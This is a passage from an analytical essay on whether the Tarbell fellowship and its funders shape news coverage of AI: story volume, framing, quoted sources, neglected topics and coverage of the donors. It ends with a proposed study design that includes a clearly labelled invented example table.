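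Many of the sources quoted in AI coverage come from industry. In a 2018 study of British news, cited in the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, a third of sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Sanchis's 2026 figures show a higher industry share, although they cover more countries and count only the top groups of commentators. Of those commentators, 30% were chief executives, 25% were other senior executives, 14% were academics, and 3% were from charities and think tanks. *Disappointment or hype?* found that articles were more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools.

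None of these studies compares grant-funded reporters with other reporters. They group articles by country, outlet or date, so a Time fellow's stories would be counted with those of the magazine's staff writers. The studies can show what typical coverage looks like, and findings from other subjects suggest where a grant might change it.

### More stories about AI

Funding very probably increased coverage of global health and climate, for example at the Mail & Guardian and AP. One would expect the Tarbell fellowship to increase coverage of AI too, but by a smaller proportion, because newsrooms were already interested in it.

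By a rough calculation using Simon's rate, an outlet that publishes 1,000 stories a month would mention AI in about 100 of them. Piper and Pearman judged fewer than one in five articles containing "AI" to be mainly about it, which would leave about 19. A fellow who wrote one story a week would add about four a month, increasing that coverage by about a fifth. The same four stories on global health would increase coverage of that subject by more than half.

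Even a fifth is probably too high for a large host, because some of the fellow's stories replace ones that a colleague would have written. In a 2025 review of Tarbell included in Manifund's database, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that the field needed more investment, since there was more technology reporting every day, but he thought Tarbell could put more money to good use. But the extra stories may be of a kind that staff reporters have little time for, such as a long investigation of a company's lobbying. In that case, a count of articles would understate what the placement added.

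The effect should be largest at small or specialised outlets. Transformer would hardly exist in its present form without Tarbell, while a class of 16 fellows spread across big newsrooms would have a much smaller effect on total national coverage. The 2024 class had only seven fellows, so the fellowship can't have caused the surge that Shen measured.

### How the stories frame AI

Scott and colleagues found that outlets with grants for a theme tended to fit events into that theme. The Future of Life Institute's grant to Tarbell favours stories about harms. By analogy, a fellow covering a new AI model might lead with what could go wrong, while a business reporter would lead with the share price.

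Two features of the fellowship make this more likely than at AP. One funder supplies nearly 90% of the recorded money, so the fellowship has no second large donor with a different outlook to satisfy. Fellows also take Tarbell's course before they reach the newsroom, whereas AP hired its climate reporters itself and had them work under its own editors.

The host's editors are a check on Tarbell's influence. They decide which pitches to accept and can send the fellow to cover a product launch, and a large organisation doesn't need Tarbell's money to stay open. But editors see only the stories a reporter proposes or turns in, and they may know less about AI than the fellow does.

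Overall coverage shows no sign that Tarbell's funders have imposed their framing on the news. According to Sanchis, AI escaping human oversight was the leading risk in 2025 coverage, but cybercrime, misinformation, autonomous weapons and surveillance overtook it in the first half of 2026, after the fellowship had more than doubled in size. However, a few dozen reporters could hardly shift coverage across 500 outlets in 45 markets, so the trend is weak evidence about the fellows' own articles.

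The sources fellows quote are likely to reveal more about the funder's influence than the tone of their stories does. If fellows quote more independent researchers and fewer executives than their colleagues do, they may be correcting a real imbalance. But a safety researcher quoted in place of a company spokesman may also depend on Coefficient Giving, just as experts quoted by NPR depended on the Gates Foundation.

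### What gets left out

A placement is less likely than a topic grant to pull reporters off other beats, because it adds a new person and funds their salary. Any harm comes when a newsroom is shrinking. NBC's layoffs and its fellowship may have been unrelated, but after both, the network had fewer journalists in total and one more on AI. Coverage can shift this way from a beat such as housing toward AI without an editor choosing between them.

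Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi concluded that stories about AI catastrophe do not distract people from AI's immediate harms, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* (2025). This suggests that, for readers, such stories don't crowd out present harms, which is the usual worry and the one implied by the Pulitzer Center's complaint about "extinction narratives." Because the result concerns the audience's attention, it leaves open whether catastrophe stories take reporting time away from present harms, as they could in a newsroom with only one AI reporter.

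The fellows may have filled some gaps. Allaham and colleagues found that people's overreliance on AI and loss of independence got the least coverage of any category, at 9.3% of articles across the six countries. The South China Morning Post story about flattering chatbots would probably belong in that category, and some of the stories about chatbots and vulnerable users might too. In this respect, the fellowship resembles the Gates Foundation's support for reporting on neglected diseases.

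It is more plausible that the funding reduces coverage of AI's benefits. Tarbell's mission statement, which Tani quotes, includes holding AI companies to account, and a fellow who hopes to be hired after the placement needs investigations to show. A careful account of an AI system that improved cancer screening could be just as useful to readers. The Examiner found only a handful of stories by fellows on positive uses of AI, though it doesn't report how many their colleagues wrote.

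### Stories about the funders

Research on advertisers suggests that any softer coverage would appear in the few stories where the funder has the most at stake. For Tarbell's donors, those would be investigations of Coefficient Giving's influence on AI policy, of the Future of Life Institute's campaigns, or of whether the dangers they warn about are real. Boseley's experience at the Guardian suggests that a journalist might avoid such a story simply because it would feel awkward.

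Tani's remark that fellows have criticised Anthropic is some evidence of their independence from donors, because he describes Coefficient Giving as having ties to the company, and Jaan Tallinn was an early investor in it. But people who worry about AI catastrophe have their own reasons to criticise a company building advanced AI. Stronger evidence would be a fellow's story that embarrassed the donors, and neither Tani nor the Examiner mentions one. Politico, which neither names as a host for fellows, ran a series of critical stories about Coefficient Giving when it was still called Open Philanthropy.

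Large hosts should reduce this problem, because any staff reporter at NBC is free to investigate Coefficient Giving. But the fellow is paid by Tarbell, may be extended for a second year, and has a professional network that began with Tarbell's course. If the fellow also understands AI philanthropy better than anyone else in the newsroom, the story may go to the one reporter with a reason to avoid it. That could become more common as the $10 million newsroom fund that Tani reported in 2026 starts paying for desks.

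### A test that researchers could run

The fellowship is unusually well suited to a proper comparison. Bylines identify the reporters, the Tarbell Center's website lists its fellows and some of their stories, and each placement runs from September to May. The next class to be chosen will enter newsrooms in September 2027, so researchers have time to publish a study plan before anyone knows the results.

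Researchers would first collect every AI story that the host newsrooms publish in three periods: the September to May before the placement, the placement itself, and the same months a year later. They would also collect the fellow's work from before the summer course. Without it, Tarbell would appear to have changed a fellow who had always written about AI risk.

Next, an assistant would remove the bylines, the outlets' names and any funding notices. Coders who don't know who funded each story would record its main risk, its tone, whether it reports any benefit, and every person it quotes. A second team would look up the quoted people's employers in grant databases to see how many receive money from Tarbell's donors. A language model could do much of the first sorting, as it did for Allaham and colleagues, if people checked a large sample.

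In an invented example, the coders find these shares of AI stories that are mainly about humans losing control of AI:

| | Before | During placement | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporter who becomes a fellow | 15% | 35% | 30% |
| Staff AI reporters at the host | 15% | 20% | 22% |

During the placement, the fellow's share rises by 20 percentage points and the staff's by five, so something other than the news must explain the remaining 15 points. In the following year, the fellow has joined the staff and Tarbell no longer pays. The fellow's share is still 15 points above its starting level, compared with seven for the other staff, a gap of eight points. A gap that persists after the funding ends would suggest that the cause is the training or an interest the reporter has developed, rather than a wish to please a current funder.

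The fellow has also changed jobs, which could alter anyone's reporting. A better comparison group would be applicants who passed Tarbell's work test and interviews but weren't chosen by a newsroom. They wanted the same career and had similar ability, and many presumably kept covering technology elsewhere. Tarbell would have to share their names, with their consent. Pulitzer Center fellows would be another useful comparison, since they also have grants to cover AI, but from funders with different worries. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism has hosted Tarbell fellows and employs one of this year's Pulitzer fellows, so some fellows could be compared within a single newsroom.

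One year's class of fellows is barely large enough to detect a difference in coverage. If 16 fellows and 16 staff reporters each wrote 40 stories, there would be 640 stories in each group. Suppose 28% of the fellows' stories and 20% of the staff reporters' stories were about loss of control. If every story were independent, the margin of error on that eight-point gap would be about five points either way. But stories by the same reporter tend to be similar. If even 5% of the variation came from differences between reporters, the margin would grow to about eight points, and the gap could be due to chance. Data from two or three classes would give a much firmer answer.

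There would be too few stories about the funders for statistical analysis, so researchers would have to read them one by one. They could list the main news events involving Coefficient Giving or the Future of Life Institute and check which host outlets covered them, who wrote the articles and whether the articles included a disclosure. They could also ask editors, in confidence, which pitches had failed.

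A fellow may also influence colleagues, by passing on contacts or explaining a technical paper. The staff's coverage would then become more like the fellow's, and comparing the two would understate the fellowship's effect. Including similar newsrooms without a fellow would help to detect this, although they are getting harder to find as Tarbell adds partners. The researchers would also need funding from someone other than Tarbell's donors or the AI companies, because critics on one side or the other would otherwise dismiss the findings.
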